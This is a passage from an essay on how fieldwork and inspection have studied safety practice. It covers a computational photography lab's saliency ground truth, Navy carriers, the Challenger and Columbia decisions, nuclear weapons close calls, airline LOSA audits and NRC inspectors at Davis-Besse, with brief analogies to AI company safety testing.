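Florian Jaton, of the University of Lausanne, had more independence. The Swiss National Science Foundation funded his research. He joined a computational photography laboratory, with its director's support, at a European technical institute he does not name, and stayed from November 2013 to December 2015. *We get the algorithms of our ground truths* (Jaton, 2017) follows one project there, by two doctoral students and a postdoctoral researcher. Jaton recorded their weekly meetings in the cafeteria and seems to have helped choose the images.

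The three researchers wanted to write a better algorithm for saliency detection, which means finding the parts of a picture that first attract a viewer's attention. Such an algorithm can help software crop or compress photographs. People disagree about what catches the eye, so the researchers had to decide what counted as a correct result before they could write an algorithm to produce it.

In image processing, researchers store such answers in a database called a ground truth, which pairs each image with the labels people have given it. They split the database at random into a training set, which they use to work out the algorithm's calculations, and a second set, which they use to score it. In Jaton's example, the database contains 48 labelled targets. The algorithm finds 30 of them and also picks out 12 things that nobody labelled. Its recall, the share of the targets it found, is 30/48,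 or about 0.63. Its precision, the share of its detections that were targets, is 30/42, or 0.71. Both figures depend on the labellers. If they had also marked six of those 12 things, the same algorithm would have a recall of 36/54, or 0.67, and a precision of 36/42, or 0.86.

In 2007, Liu and colleagues created the first ground truth for saliency detection in ordinary photographs. They collected 130,099 images and kept the 20,840 that, in their view, contained only one salient object. Three people drew a rectangle around that object in each picture. Only images whose rectangles shared at least 80% of their pixels were kept, which left about 13,000. Nine more people then labelled 5,000 of these, and the average of their rectangles became the correct answer.

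With this procedure, Liu and colleagues turned a vague question into one with a measurable answer, so other teams could compete on it. They also removed the pictures on which people disagreed, so an algorithm could score well without being tested on a crowded street or a family photograph. Wang and Li pointed out in 2008 that, because the "correct" answers were rectangles, an algorithm that traced an object's outline exactly would score lower than one that returned a crude box. They drew outlines for 300 of the images.

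The three researchers Jaton studied considered the existing pictures too simple, and wanted an algorithm that could handle several objects at once, give weight to faces, and rank one face above another. No existing ground truth contained answers of this kind, so they spent months making one. They gathered 800 photographs, mostly from Flickr, of which 632 showed faces. One student wanted to leave out a basketball picture because viewers might recognise the players and look at them for that reason.

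The researchers then paid about $950 to have 30 online workers draw rectangles around whatever caught their attention. They would have preferred exact outlines, but thought the workers would draw these badly, or too slowly and expensively. They overlaid the rectangles to see where people agreed, and used a standard formula to remove the areas of weaker agreement. They then spent a week tracing outlines by hand in the remaining areas. Each outlined face or object received a number for how much attention the workers had given to that area. The correct answers therefore depended on the workers' choices, the formula, and three people's judgment of where each face or object ended.

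### Programming and formulating

Jaton's 2021 book, *The Constitution of Algorithms*, calls this work ground-truthing and describes two related activities, programming and formulating. In the saliency project, programming included building the web page where the workers drew their rectangles, which took seven scripts and about a thousand lines of code. The researchers knew numerical software well but had no particular training in web development. Formulating was the search for mathematical relations between the images and the labelled answers. The researchers randomly selected 250 images as a training set and looked for numerical features that would lead from each image to its labelled answers. Finding, checking and coding these features took almost a month.

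The activities do not follow one another neatly. The researchers decided to include faces partly because one student already had a program that detected faces and another had one that separated objects from their background. They settled for rectangles because a web page could collect them cheaply. So the available programs and methods influenced how the researchers defined the problem, although a published paper normally presents that definition as the starting point.

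Of the three activities, the book presents only programming as resistant to ethnographic scrutiny. A programmer may sit in silence for an hour and delete most of what appears on the screen, so the observer has to ask what happened or learn to program. Jaton thinks the effort is worthwhile because people now repeatedly dispute what algorithms do, and they should be able to find out how algorithms are made (quoted in The Next Web, 2022). Wu (2024), who proposes using such fieldwork in audits, credits Jaton with the term "AI lab study", which means a laboratory study that follows the building of an AI model as it happens.

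### A rejected paper

The three researchers' algorithm performed significantly better than all the leading ones on the part of the new database they had set aside for scoring. They submitted a paper on this to an important European conference, and the reviewers rejected it in June 2014. The main complaint was that the researchers had tested the algorithm only on their own ground truth. One reviewer asked for results on other databases, reported separately for pictures with and without faces.

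Jaton asked one of the students why they had not done this. The student answered that most of the other databases had fewer than about ten pictures with faces and usually showed a car or a bird in the middle, so they did not cover what the algorithm was for. The tests would have been easy to run, but Jaton thinks the main reason for not running them was that the older algorithms would have done better on the older databases. The student does not say this in the words Jaton quotes.

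Jaton concludes that, at least to a certain extent, "we get the algorithms of our ground truths", and that algorithms built on different ground truths cannot be ranked against each other. The first claim is well supported, but the second goes too far. Someone who wants to crop holiday photographs could run both algorithms on a few hundred of them and see which does better, though the result would hold only for holiday photographs. The reviewers were right to ask for the missing figures, since readers could have used them to see what the new algorithm did less well in exchange for handling faces and crowded scenes.

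A year later, the researchers submitted the same database and algorithm to a smaller conference. This time they presented the database as the contribution and the algorithm as an example of what one could do with it, and they won a prize for the best short paper.

Wu remarks that scientific reports tend to give "purified accounts" of how people reached their decisions. Even in the saliency project, which was honest work, the reviewers could see that a comparison was missing, but only someone in the cafeteria could learn why. For a safety test, the reason might matter a great deal. A developer might skip a public test because it measures the wrong thing or because the model would do badly on it. Both may be true, as in the saliency project.

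### From labelled images to large models

Ground-truthing has a close counterpart in safety testing. Somebody writes the dangerous requests, decides which answers count as harmful, and throws out the requests on which the labellers disagree. If a company then trains a filter on these labels and tests it on more data produced the same way, the filter may score very well and still miss the kind of request the labellers disagreed about. An observer could record which cases people discarded and what they said as they did so.

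The idea fits the large models themselves less well. The saliency researchers decided in advance what their algorithm should find, whereas a company that trains a language model on a vast amount of text does not list all the model's abilities beforehand and has to test for some of them afterwards. Neither Forsythe nor Jaton watched anyone judge the results of such tests.

Neither Forsythe nor Jaton watched anyone decide whether to release a powerful product. The worst outcome for the saliency group was a rejected paper, and nobody had a commercial deadline or a security rule that kept the observer out of meetings. Forsythe saw how professional rank could silence people who knew better, which probably happens in companies too. But her evidence comes from a university project with a few physicians, and it would be rash to infer from it how often staff at a frontier AI company keep quiet, or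 about what.

Some of the work was out of sight even in these open laboratories. Jaton's article has almost nothing about the 30 people who drew the rectangles, because they worked elsewhere through a crowdsourcing company. Large developers also use outside workers to label and rate answers, so an observer who stays with the safety team could miss the people whose judgments the team relies on. One remedy is to study several places at once. Engdahl does this for computer vision in *Pixels and Weights*, a sociology dissertation from Lund University. The fieldwork, in several research laboratories, covers how people develop models, build the datasets for testing them, and put them to use.

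## Aircraft carriers and the Challenger launch: watching safety in hazardous work

A mistake in Guillemin's laboratory or in the saliency project could waste time or money, or prevent a publication. By the 1980s, social scientists were also studying workplaces where a mistake could kill people. A group from the University of California, Berkeley, went to sea on US Navy aircraft carriers to find out why the ships had so few serious accidents. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used archives and interviews to explain why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart about a minute after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard.

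### The Berkeley group at sea

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technical systems are bound to fail badly sooner or later. They are complex, so faults combine in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled, so trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, started from the puzzle that a few organisations seemed to do this kind of work and hardly ever failed. The group studied air traffic control, an electricity company and aircraft carriers, and called them high-reliability organisations.

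Gene Rochlin had trained as a physicist, Karlene Roberts was a psychologist, and Todd La Porte was a political scientist. La Porte had also been a Marine Corps pilot, and Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* credits him with getting the team aboard. *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (Bourrier, 2011) reports that the three followed two carriers, the Carl Vinson and the Enterprise, over three years, going to sea for five to ten days at a time. One might watch the flight deck, another the bridge, and the third might learn in the tower how the crew launched and recovered aircraft. They typed up field notes every few hours when the pace allowed.

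Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, recalls that questionnaires and formal interviews were of little value, because researchers need to know roughly what goes on in an organisation before they can write questions about it. The work was too dangerous for them to join in. In *How to Hunt a Very Reliable Organization* (2011), Rochlin describes the fieldwork as being as intimate as participant observation, although "we could only observe, and not participate". (One of the team did try arranging aircraft on the crew's model of the deck, and jammed it so thoroughly that on the real ship someone would have had to push a plane over the side.)

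A carrier launches and lands jets on a short, moving runway, close to fuel and live bombs, with a mostly very young crew. The researchers, who had expected a constant series of orders and salutes, found that during flight operations even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to halt the flying immediately if they saw a danger, without asking a superior. Officers might criticise the decision later, but they did not punish sailors for being wrong and often praised them publicly for being right. Officers from different units planned the next day's flights by arguing in person and by phone, and turned to higher authority only when stuck.

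Roberts lists "deference to expertise" among the main findings of the early research. In emergencies and busy periods, the people who know most about the problem make the decisions, whatever their rank. In routine periods, decisions follow the hierarchy. The sailor who halts the flying may not be an expert, but may be the person who can see what is wrong. Either way, people will use this authority only if they trust their superiors not to punish them for it. An observer in an AI company could ask who last tried to stop a launch and what happened to them afterwards.

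The carriers also had a lot of redundancy, meaning backup for when something or someone fails. This included spare computers, antennas and aircraft, as well as people checking each other. When a jet lands, its tailhook catches a cable attached to engines below the deck, which the crew has to set for the aircraft's weight and speed. Separate teams in different compartments set the four engines by hand, people in two other places repeat the settings, and as many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening. At first the researchers heard only chatter, but with experience they realised that the crew was listening for departures from the usual pattern.

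In April 1987 the Enterprise made its 250,000th such landing, which represents about a million settings with no recorded setting error that cost an aircraft. Experienced crew members guessed that there had been six or seven serious errors of this kind across the whole fleet in twenty years. But the Navy did not record errors that somebody caught in time, so nobody can tell whether the teams almost never made a mistake or made many that the listeners corrected. An observer in the compartments could have counted the corrected mistakes.

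Almost the entire crew of an aircraft carrier changed about every forty months, and half of the officers changed every year. Rochlin and colleagues wanted to know how the ships stayed safe despite this turnover. Chief petty officers, who are senior enlisted specialists, carried their skills from ship to ship. Nearly everyone was teaching one job while learning another, so the ship seemed to the researchers like "one gigantic school". They even thought the turnover helped, since newcomers question old habits and a settled crew may become complacent.

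The researchers had some direct evidence that training mattered. One carrier lost two weeks of its preparation period to save money, and had to finish training during a demanding exercise in mid-ocean. The crew managed it, but the risks were visibly higher and morale suffered. The evidence on turnover is weaker, because the researchers had no carrier with a stable crew for comparison. They also couldn't separate the effect of the crew's habits from the effect of better equipment. Annual losses of naval aircraft fell from 776 in 1954 to seven in 2015, according to US Navy figures reported by Flight Safety Australia, but carriers also acquired angled decks, better landing lights and radar control in the decades after the Second World War.

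### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Vaughan began her research shortly after the Challenger accident, so she did not observe NASA preparing for the launch. She calls her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a historical ethnography, meaning that she used records and interviews to reconstruct how engineers and managers had understood their work before they knew the outcome. According to *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (Vaughan, 2024), the presidential commission on the accident had left engineering documents, memos and more than 9,000 pages of interviews in the National Archives. She analyzed these at length before beginning her own interviews in 1992, and she interviewed some people repeatedly.

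Many people believed that NASA managers, under pressure to keep to the schedule, had knowingly overridden engineers' warnings. According to the study guide SuperSummary, Vaughan also began with the hypothesis that people had broken rules, but she had to abandon it because of what she found in the records.

A joint in one of the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters failed. Each booster was built in segments, and two rubber O-rings, one backing up the other, kept hot gas from escaping where the segments met. The design did not allow for any damage to the rings, but on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, hot gas eroded one of them. Engineers from NASA and Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that built the boosters, examined the ring, calculated that it could have taken more damage and still sealed, and concluded that flying again was safe. In her chapter for a NASA history of spaceflight (2006),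 Vaughan stresses this first acceptance of damage because engineers used it as a precedent for later ones.

More damage appeared in 1984. According to the presidential commission's report, the engineers calculated that gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a ring missing 0.095 inches had still sealed in a laboratory test. They concluded that erosion was no reason to delay later launches. The designers had ruled out any erosion, and engineers worked out a permissible amount only after the damage began.

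In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why the damage did not alarm the engineers more. The signals were mixed, because a flight with little or no damage often followed a bad one, and the engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Other signals seemed weak because the circumstances were unusual. In January 1985, after exceptionally cold weather in Florida, gas got past the first ring in two joints, but hardly anyone expected such cold to return soon. Later, damage became so frequent that people took it as a sign that the boosters were working as predicted. Some engineers were still worried and said so in memos. In July 1985, Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned his superiors that a failed joint could kill the crew.

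Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept warning signs as normal because earlier ones did no visible harm. In Vaughan's account, the deviations were the hardware's departures from its design. The staff followed their procedures, and running the tests, doing the calculations and holding the reviews made them more confident that the shuttle was safe. People now often use the term differently, for staff who get into the habit of skipping safety rules. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, for example, describes the deviations at NASA as departures from safety protocols.

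NASA halted flights for problems that clearly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not for ambiguous ones. To win approval for the shuttle, NASA's leaders had persuaded Congress that it would more or less pay its own way by carrying cargo on a regular schedule. Vaughan argues that NASA had the money to redesign hardware but not the time, so it would not delay a flight unless the data showed a serious threat. She calls the resulting mixture of engineering standards, paperwork and deadlines a culture of production.

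Before each launch, NASA also held a Flight Readiness Review, in which people at four successive levels questioned the engineers' risk assessments. The reviews were open and adversarial, yet none of them stopped flights with eroding rings. Vaughan attributes this to what she calls structural secrecy. When an organisation divides up its work and people depend on each other for information, those responsible for oversight may not see how serious a problem is, even if nobody conceals anything. The upper levels knew about the erosion but relied on the project engineers' analysis, and each level passed on the conclusion that it was safe to fly. NASA's internal safety staff depended on the agency for funding and could not run their own tests, while an outside safety panel visited only occasionally. Directors who approve an AI model after reading only a summary of its safety tests would be in much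 the same position.

### The night before the launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast for Florida, more than thirty people in three places joined a telephone conference about whether to launch. Thiokol's engineers feared that the rubber O-rings would be too stiff in the cold to seal the joints in time. They recommended waiting until the rings were at least 53°F (12°C), their temperature on the coldest earlier launch. NASA managers objected that gas had also got past a ring on one of the warmest launches, so the data did not show that cold was to blame.

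Thiokol then asked for a few minutes off the line. Its engineers kept arguing against the launch, but senior managers overruled them and told NASA that Thiokol now recommended launching. Nobody in Utah told the people at the other sites that the engineers still objected.

Vaughan thinks the managers who approved the Challenger launch were following their usual practice, although the decision looks very much like giving in to a timetable. NASA's engineers settled disputes with numbers, and reviewers were supposed to attack weak arguments. Thiokol's engineers had a well-founded worry but little data, and for years the company had told NASA in its analyses that the joint was an acceptable risk. In Vaughan's view, the managers asked for the same proof they would have asked for on any other night.

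Vaughan may be too easy on the managers. Thiokol staff testified that they normally had to prove it was safe to launch, but this time had to prove it was unsafe. Managers who demand strict proof only from people who want a delay may be yielding to the schedule, even if they sincerely believe they are upholding standards. Vaughan's case is much stronger for the five years before the conference, when engineers and managers together accepted repeated O-ring damage. New managers would have inherited the same analyses, reviews and timetable, so NASA could not have solved the problem by replacing a few people, as it could have if they had simply broken the rules.

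Vaughan worked from archives, so she could follow a decision through five years of documents, many written by people who did not yet know the decision would matter. Few observers could have stayed that long or known which booster joint to watch. Her interviews are less reliable in one respect, because people gave them after seven astronauts had died and had good reason to make their earlier decisions sound sensible. The memos and review papers from before the accident are therefore better evidence.

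### Close calls in the nuclear archives

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the Berkeley group's ideas with Perrow's in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. In a passage that appears in Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019), he credits the reliability researchers with the more plausible belief that a well-designed organisation can make up for its members' failings, and denies that they naively expected people to be perfectly rational.

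Sagan tested this belief on the US military's control of nuclear weapons. It was a favourable case for the reliability researchers, since the forces had discipline, money and many layers of backup, and had never had an accidental nuclear explosion. But Sagan searched formerly classified archives and found a history of close calls largely unknown to outsiders.

One of them happened at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, as Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) recounts from his book. When the alert began, an Atlas missile was ready for a test launch. The base fitted nuclear warheads to its other missiles, then launched the test missile on schedule. If Soviet leaders had known about the warheads and detected the launch, they might have mistaken it for the start of an attack.

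In another of Sagan's cases, a backup created a danger. In the 1960s the US Air Force kept an armed bomber in the air near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the base. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. There was no nuclear explosion, but one at the base could have destroyed both the radar and the bomber, and commanders might have concluded that war had begun.

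In a conference abstract, *Limits of safety*, Sagan gives three reasons why such organisations cannot be made perfectly safe. Backups can fail together for reasons nobody noticed, failures spread quickly through a tightly coupled system, and people's interests interfere with learning. For example, an officer whose unit nearly caused a disaster may prefer to leave the incident out of the report.

A visitor in an ordinary week would have seen none of this. To learn about events that happen once in several years, a researcher needs records, preferably ones the organisation has not had a chance to edit. But records contain only what somebody chose to write down, which on the carriers did not include the settings the crew had corrected.

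The close calls do not settle the argument between Sagan and the reliability researchers, because Sagan can say that luck stopped a failure from growing and the researchers can say that a safeguard worked. To settle it, one would have to find out in each case whether a procedure or chance prevented the disaster, and in the Vandenberg case it is hard to name a procedure that did.

### The Navy's guests

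Perrow accused the Berkeley researchers of "going native", as critics had once accused Cushing among the Zuni. He had some grounds for suspicion. They published in the Navy's own professional journal, where they thanked their "gracious host", and one of their conclusions, that carriers need a minimum of money and time at sea, was likely to please the Navy. As Roberts acknowledges, they had also chosen organisations with good records, so they could not show that organisations with bad records lacked the same habits. Vaughan's study has the opposite problem, because she started from a disaster, and other organisations may accept anomalies for years without having one.

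But their article also criticises the Navy. They report the dangers of shortened training, suggest that an overambitious exercise helped cause the then-recent grounding of the Enterprise off San Diego, and describe the Navy as a "can-do" organisation that is reluctant to admit when it isn't ready. Bourrier adds that the researchers spread out around the ship to reduce individual bias, and that Perrow and Sagan relied on documents produced after the event, whereas the Berkeley group had been on board.

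La Porte replied to the critics in "A Strawman Speaks Up" (1994), denying that the group's work competed with Perrow's and presenting it as a continuation. The researchers had asked how some organisations do far better than one would expect from Perrow's argument. They had not claimed that these organisations would never have an accident. Rochlin thought "reliability-seeking" would have been a better label, because "high-reliability" sounds like a fixed standard that an organisation has met. He was right to worry, since companies and hospitals have since adopted the label as a mark of excellence.

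This answers the charge that the group promised perfect safety, but not the charge that it saw too favourable a picture. Bourrier, who admires the group, concedes that it published little about its arrangements with its hosts, so readers cannot judge how these affected what it saw. Vaughan later provided a partial check by studying air traffic control, one of the group's original cases. She listened in alongside controllers at four facilities in and around Boston, mainly in 2000 and 2001, and concluded that they mostly get safety right despite old equipment and staff shortages. Her earlier book was about the Challenger disaster, so it is hard to suspect her of favouring success stories, although she too needed her hosts' permission.

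Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) think the two camps were arguing about different things and confused reliability with safety. A system is reliable if it does what people designed it to do, which may still be dangerous. The missile at Vandenberg launched on schedule, which made the launch both reliable and dangerous. An AI company could also run every test in its policy on time and still be testing for the wrong thing.

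### Vaughan and the Columbia inquiry

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had hit and damaged its wing. A few days after the accident, NASA's shuttle programme manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a piece of foam about that size and dismissed it as a probable cause, saying, "We were comfortable with it."

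Vaughan testified before the Columbia Accident Investigation Board and then joined its staff as a researcher and writer. NASA's history volume credits her with most of chapter 8 of the board's report, which compares the Columbia and Challenger accidents. Foam had hit the shuttle on its first flight, in 1981, although the design did not permit it. Engineers had expected from the start to replace damaged heat tiles after flights, so they treated foam strikes as a maintenance problem. In the years before the Columbia accident, nobody wrote worried memos about foam like those Thiokol's engineers had written about O-rings. A researcher who relied on documents could easily have missed the problem, and so could an observer who did not know what the design allowed.

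The board also had to explain why the reforms after Challenger had failed. The 1986 commission had mostly blamed individual managers and poor communication. NASA transferred the managers or let them retire early, kept better records of anomalies, and gave engineers and astronauts a larger part in launch reviews. It set up a new safety office at headquarters but did not give it the direct authority over all safety work that the commission had asked for. Local safety offices still got their money from the activities they were supposed to check. Decisions by the White House and Congress later undermined some of the other changes.

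In his chapter of the NASA volume, La Porte stresses that organisations need outside watchers, such as congressional committees, to stay reliable. But in Vaughan's account, Congress was also a source of the pressure to fly.

Partly at Vaughan's urging, the Columbia board gave organisational causes the same weight as technical ones. It also recommended an independent technical authority, with its own funding, to rule on any exception to the engineering requirements. The people responsible for the schedule would then no longer decide whether to accept an anomaly. The Berkeley group had never sought this kind of influence. Bourrier quotes Rochlin as saying that their purpose was not to make things work better. Vaughan got the backing of an official inquiry with a duty to report only after a second accident, seven years after her book.

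Soon after the report appeared, she met staff at headquarters and joined a conference of NASA's top forty leaders. She warned that budget and schedule pressure remained. According to Sigma Pi Sigma's *Space is Hard*, NASA worked harder to fly safely and to change its culture after it resumed flights in 2005. On the first of those flights, another large piece of foam came off the tank. It did no serious harm, but NASA stopped launching for almost a year to deal with the problem. Before Columbia, it had not stopped launches because of foam.

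The shuttle made 22 flights between 2005 and its retirement in 2011 without a major incident. It's hard to say how much the change in culture contributed, because NASA also altered the tank and had astronauts inspect the heat shield in orbit. Nor are 22 safe flights many, since the shuttle had flown safely 24 times before Challenger.

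## Observers in cockpits and nuclear plants: observation used as inspection

The Berkeley group and Vaughan studied hazardous work as scholars, and nobody had to act on what they wrote. In aviation and nuclear power, watching people work has become part of routine oversight. An airline that runs a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) puts trained observers in the cockpit on ordinary flights. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors at power plants for years at a time.

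### How a cockpit audit works

In 1994 Delta Air Lines had a new course in crew resource management, which teaches pilots to communicate, divide up the work and check each other. Its managers wanted to know whether pilots did these things on real flights. They had results from simulators and from line checks, in which an examiner grades a crew in flight, but pilots tend to follow procedures more closely when someone is grading them. *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)* (Klinect, Murray and colleagues, 2003) reports that observers from Delta and the University of Texas made more than 450 observations within three months from the jump seat, a spare seat in the cockpit.

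Klinect and colleagues helped develop the method, which took its present form in 1996, when the Texas researchers worked with Continental Airlines. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency, later endorsed it and published a manual, ICAO's *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* (2002). ICAO's case for watching normal flights is that accident investigators mostly learn about failures, while crews don't report shortcuts that everyone takes. (It calls these shortcuts "normalization of deviance", in the looser sense of the term.)

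Observers record threats and errors. A threat is a problem from outside the crew that they have to deal with, such as bad weather, a late change of runway or a fuelling mistake by ground staff. An error is something the crew does or fails to do, contrary to the rules or to what the crew or the company intended. ICAO distinguishes five kinds of error.

| Kind of error | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
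| Intentional non-compliance | The crew knowingly departs from a rule | Both pilots repeatedly skip the cross-check of a new altitude |
| Procedural | The crew means to follow the rule but slips or forgets | A pilot misses an item on a checklist |
| Communication | Someone misunderstands a message or fails to pass it on | The crew misinterprets an instruction from air traffic control |
| Proficiency | A pilot lacks knowledge or flying skill | A pilot new to the aircraft lands left of the centre line |
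| Operational decision | The crew takes an unnecessary risk that no rule covers | The crew flies through known wind shear instead of going around |

For each error, the observer notes who made it, who noticed it, and what happened next. The crew may "trap" the error (catch it before it matters), make it worse, or fail to respond. An error that nobody traps may do no harm, or it may lead to another error or to an "undesired aircraft state", such as flying at the wrong altitude.

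The observation form has worksheets for threats and errors, ratings from 1 (poor) to 4 (outstanding) for behaviour such as briefing and monitoring, and space for a written account of each phase of the flight. In a quiet period the observer asks the pilots how they would improve safety. ICAO's completed sample form describes a flight from Pittsburgh to Los Angeles. The captain hurries the preparations and distracts the first officer, who has flown this type of aircraft for only a month. The first officer forgets to set the speed markers for take-off, skips the checklist item that should have revealed the mistake, and notices only as the aircraft accelerates down the runway. Nobody has discussed what to do if they have to abandon the take-off, although construction has closed the last 2,000 feet of the runway. Near Los Angeles the controllers change the landing runway at short notice, and the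 crew handles the change so well that the observer gives several 4s.

The sample also shows how much the observer has to interpret. The pilots failed several times to cross-check altitude changes during the climb, and the observer coded this as intentional because it kept happening. An ethnographer would want to ask the pilots before deciding whether they had done it on purpose.

Airlines therefore train their observers to code the same event in the same way. Klinect and colleagues describe a five-day course, with two days in a classroom, two on trial observations, and one to correct differences and settle logistics. Most observers are ordinary pilots at the airline, and a few are outsiders, typically retired pilots who have worked on audits elsewhere. Each observer does at most 15 observations, because writing one up can take three or four hours.

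### Consent, names and the checking of data

Klinect and colleagues write that pilots who feared for their jobs might "fake good performance". To prevent this, the observer asks each crew for permission, and a crew can refuse without giving a reason. If many crews refuse, they advise suspending the audit. Observers leave names, dates and flight numbers off the form. Management and the pilots' union sign an agreement that nobody will use the observations for discipline. Each also draws up a list of possible observers, and only people on both lists are invited to observe. Klinect and colleagues knew of no case, in more than 2,200 audited flights, where an airline had disciplined a pilot because of an observation.

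The sample form omits names, but it gives the route, the aircraft type, the length of the delay, and each pilot's home base and years of experience. A colleague could probably work out from these details who was flying, so it matters who holds the forms. When the manual was written, they went straight to the University of Texas.

Joint sponsorship also makes managers more willing to accept the results. ICAO describes a large airline whose safety department once ran a similar audit by itself. The data were sound, but the flight operations and training departments felt threatened and were not very receptive. A few years later, all three departments and the union ran a LOSA together, and it succeeded.

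After the flights, representatives of several departments and the union review the raw data together. If an observer has logged a missed callout as an error but the airline's manual doesn't require that callout, they delete the entry. This makes the counts consistent, but it also means the airline's own manual largely determines what is an error. A risky habit that the manual allows will stay in the data only if the observer classed it as a bad decision. The people deleting entries have an interest in the result, but management's interests differ from the union's, which offers some protection.

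The analysts then look for patterns, such as a checklist that crews often rush or an airport where approaches go badly. These become "targets for enhancement". The analysts describe the problems and leave the remedies to the airline, which can repeat the audit after two or three years to see whether anything has changed.

### One airline's results

ICAO gives figures from 100 flights between 1996 and 1998 at an airline it does not name. The airline is probably Continental, since Klinect and colleagues credit Continental with the first audit of this kind, in 1996. Observers recorded errors on 74% of the flights, with an average of two per flight, and 85% of the errors had no consequences.

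The airline set up committees on checklists and on unstabilised approaches, in which an aircraft nears the runway too fast, too steeply or before it is set up for landing. It also rewrote procedures and changed its training. Between 1996 and 1998, the share of errors that crews trapped rose from 15% to 55%. Checklist errors fell from 25% to 15%, and unstabilised approaches from 34.2% to 13.1%. Klinect and colleagues quote a Continental manager who reported 70% fewer non-conforming approaches in a follow-up audit in 2000 than in 1996.

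The figure for approaches is the most convincing, because the airline's flight recorders, which work the same way with or without an observer aboard, showed a similar decline. But the standard changed between the two counts. ICAO describes the 1998 criteria as stricter, but also reports that the airline had replaced "perfect approach" requirements with tolerances, which sounds more lenient. The rise in trapped errors is harder to interpret, because the airline had trained its pilots in managing errors and they may have taken particular care to show those skills when observed.

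In 1996 crews trapped only 15% of their errors. If about 85% of errors did no harm that year too, most of those did no harm even though the crew took no action. ICAO infers that aviation has strong defences. It may well be right, but NASA's engineers had also seen eroded O-rings do no harm on many flights before the Challenger accident.

Other airlines adopted the method, including Cathay Pacific, Qantas and Singapore Airlines, and by 2005 people were adapting it to flight dispatch, apron work and air traffic control (Flight Safety Foundation, 2005). IranAir ran its first audit in 2009 and a second to measure improvement. A safety specialist there, quoted by Flight Safety Foundation, argued that flight recorders can't capture how a crew behaves or the circumstances it faces. But recorders also cover flights without an observer, so an airline learns more by using both.

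### Inspectors who live near the plant

The nuclear programme is older. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* dates its start to June 1974, when the NRC's predecessor began posting inspectors to plants as a trial. The NRC formally adopted the idea in 1977 and expanded it faster after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. By 1981 every operating plant had a resident inspector, and each now has at least two.

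Resident inspectors are government employees, and section 50.70 of the federal nuclear regulations entitles them to the same access as regular plant staff. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* contains details of their routine in the late 1990s. The inspectors read plant workers' fault reports, watched maintenance and tests, and discussed the plant's condition with a branch chief at one of the NRC's four regional offices. The branch chief took the main points to a daily meeting with regional managers. The inspectors also entered the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, during refuelling shutdowns, and wrote an inspection report about every six weeks.

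The NRC tries to prevent capture by limiting how close inspectors get to the people they inspect. Inspectors may stay at one plant for no more than seven years, according to NRC (2022). They must disclose any earlier relationship with plant staff or contractors, and the agency discourages them from social activities that include plant employees, although they usually live in the same communities. They also occasionally inspect other sites to stay objective.

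A drawback of rotation is that a new inspector doesn't remember what the plant was like five years ago. In the 1990s, commissioners asked their staff to weigh objectivity against continuity. NRC (1997) reported that resident inspectors had less experience on average than in the past, and that the rate at which they left the programme had risen in each of the previous four years.

### The hole in the reactor head at Davis-Besse

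The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, run by FirstEnergy, had resident inspectors throughout the years when acid ate a hole in the top of its reactor. The reactor sits in a steel vessel, and nozzles for the control rods pass through the vessel's bolted lid, known as the head. The cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. When this water leaks out, it turns to steam and leaves behind the acid, which can corrode carbon steel quickly.

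On 5 March 2002, a cracked nozzle tipped sideways after workers had repaired it. Next to it they found a cavity covering 20 to 30 square inches and extending through more than six inches of carbon steel to a thin stainless-steel lining. The lining had been holding in the reactor's cooling water at about 2,150 pounds per square inch, although it was not designed to.

There had been signs for years. Boric acid kept clogging the air coolers in the containment, and from November 1998 to February 2002 workers cleaned them 28 times while the reactor was running. The radiation monitors' filters normally lasted a month but at times needed replacing daily, and in May 1999 they began to turn reddish-brown. A laboratory found iron oxide on them and thought it had probably come from a very small steam leak. Workers also found boric acid on the head during the refuelling shutdowns of 1996, 1998 and 2000.

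The resident inspectors knew about most of this. In 1999 they mentioned the leakage or its effects in five reports in a row, and in the last they noted that the source of the corrosion was still unknown. The company had plausible explanations, first a leaking relief valve and then leaking flanges above the head, but its staff had checked the flanges in 1999 and found no leaks.

The clearest opportunity came in the spring of 2000. A plant report, with pictures attached, described about 15 gallons of dried, red-brown deposits that had come out through openings around the head. The senior resident inspector knew about deposits but did not investigate or tell his supervisor. He later told the task force that he remembered white crystals and no sign of large amounts. He had reviewed the plant's corrosion programme the year before and trusted it to deal with the problem. *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power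 Plant*, a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, includes a picture of rust and boric acid on the head and identifies it as one shown to the resident inspector during that shutdown.

The NRC's task force concluded that the damage was preventable. It blamed the NRC and the industry for failing to learn from earlier leaks, the plant for neglecting safety problems, and the NRC for not putting together what it knew. By the spring of 2000, the resident inspectors had most, if not all, of the information they needed to work out that the nozzles were leaking.

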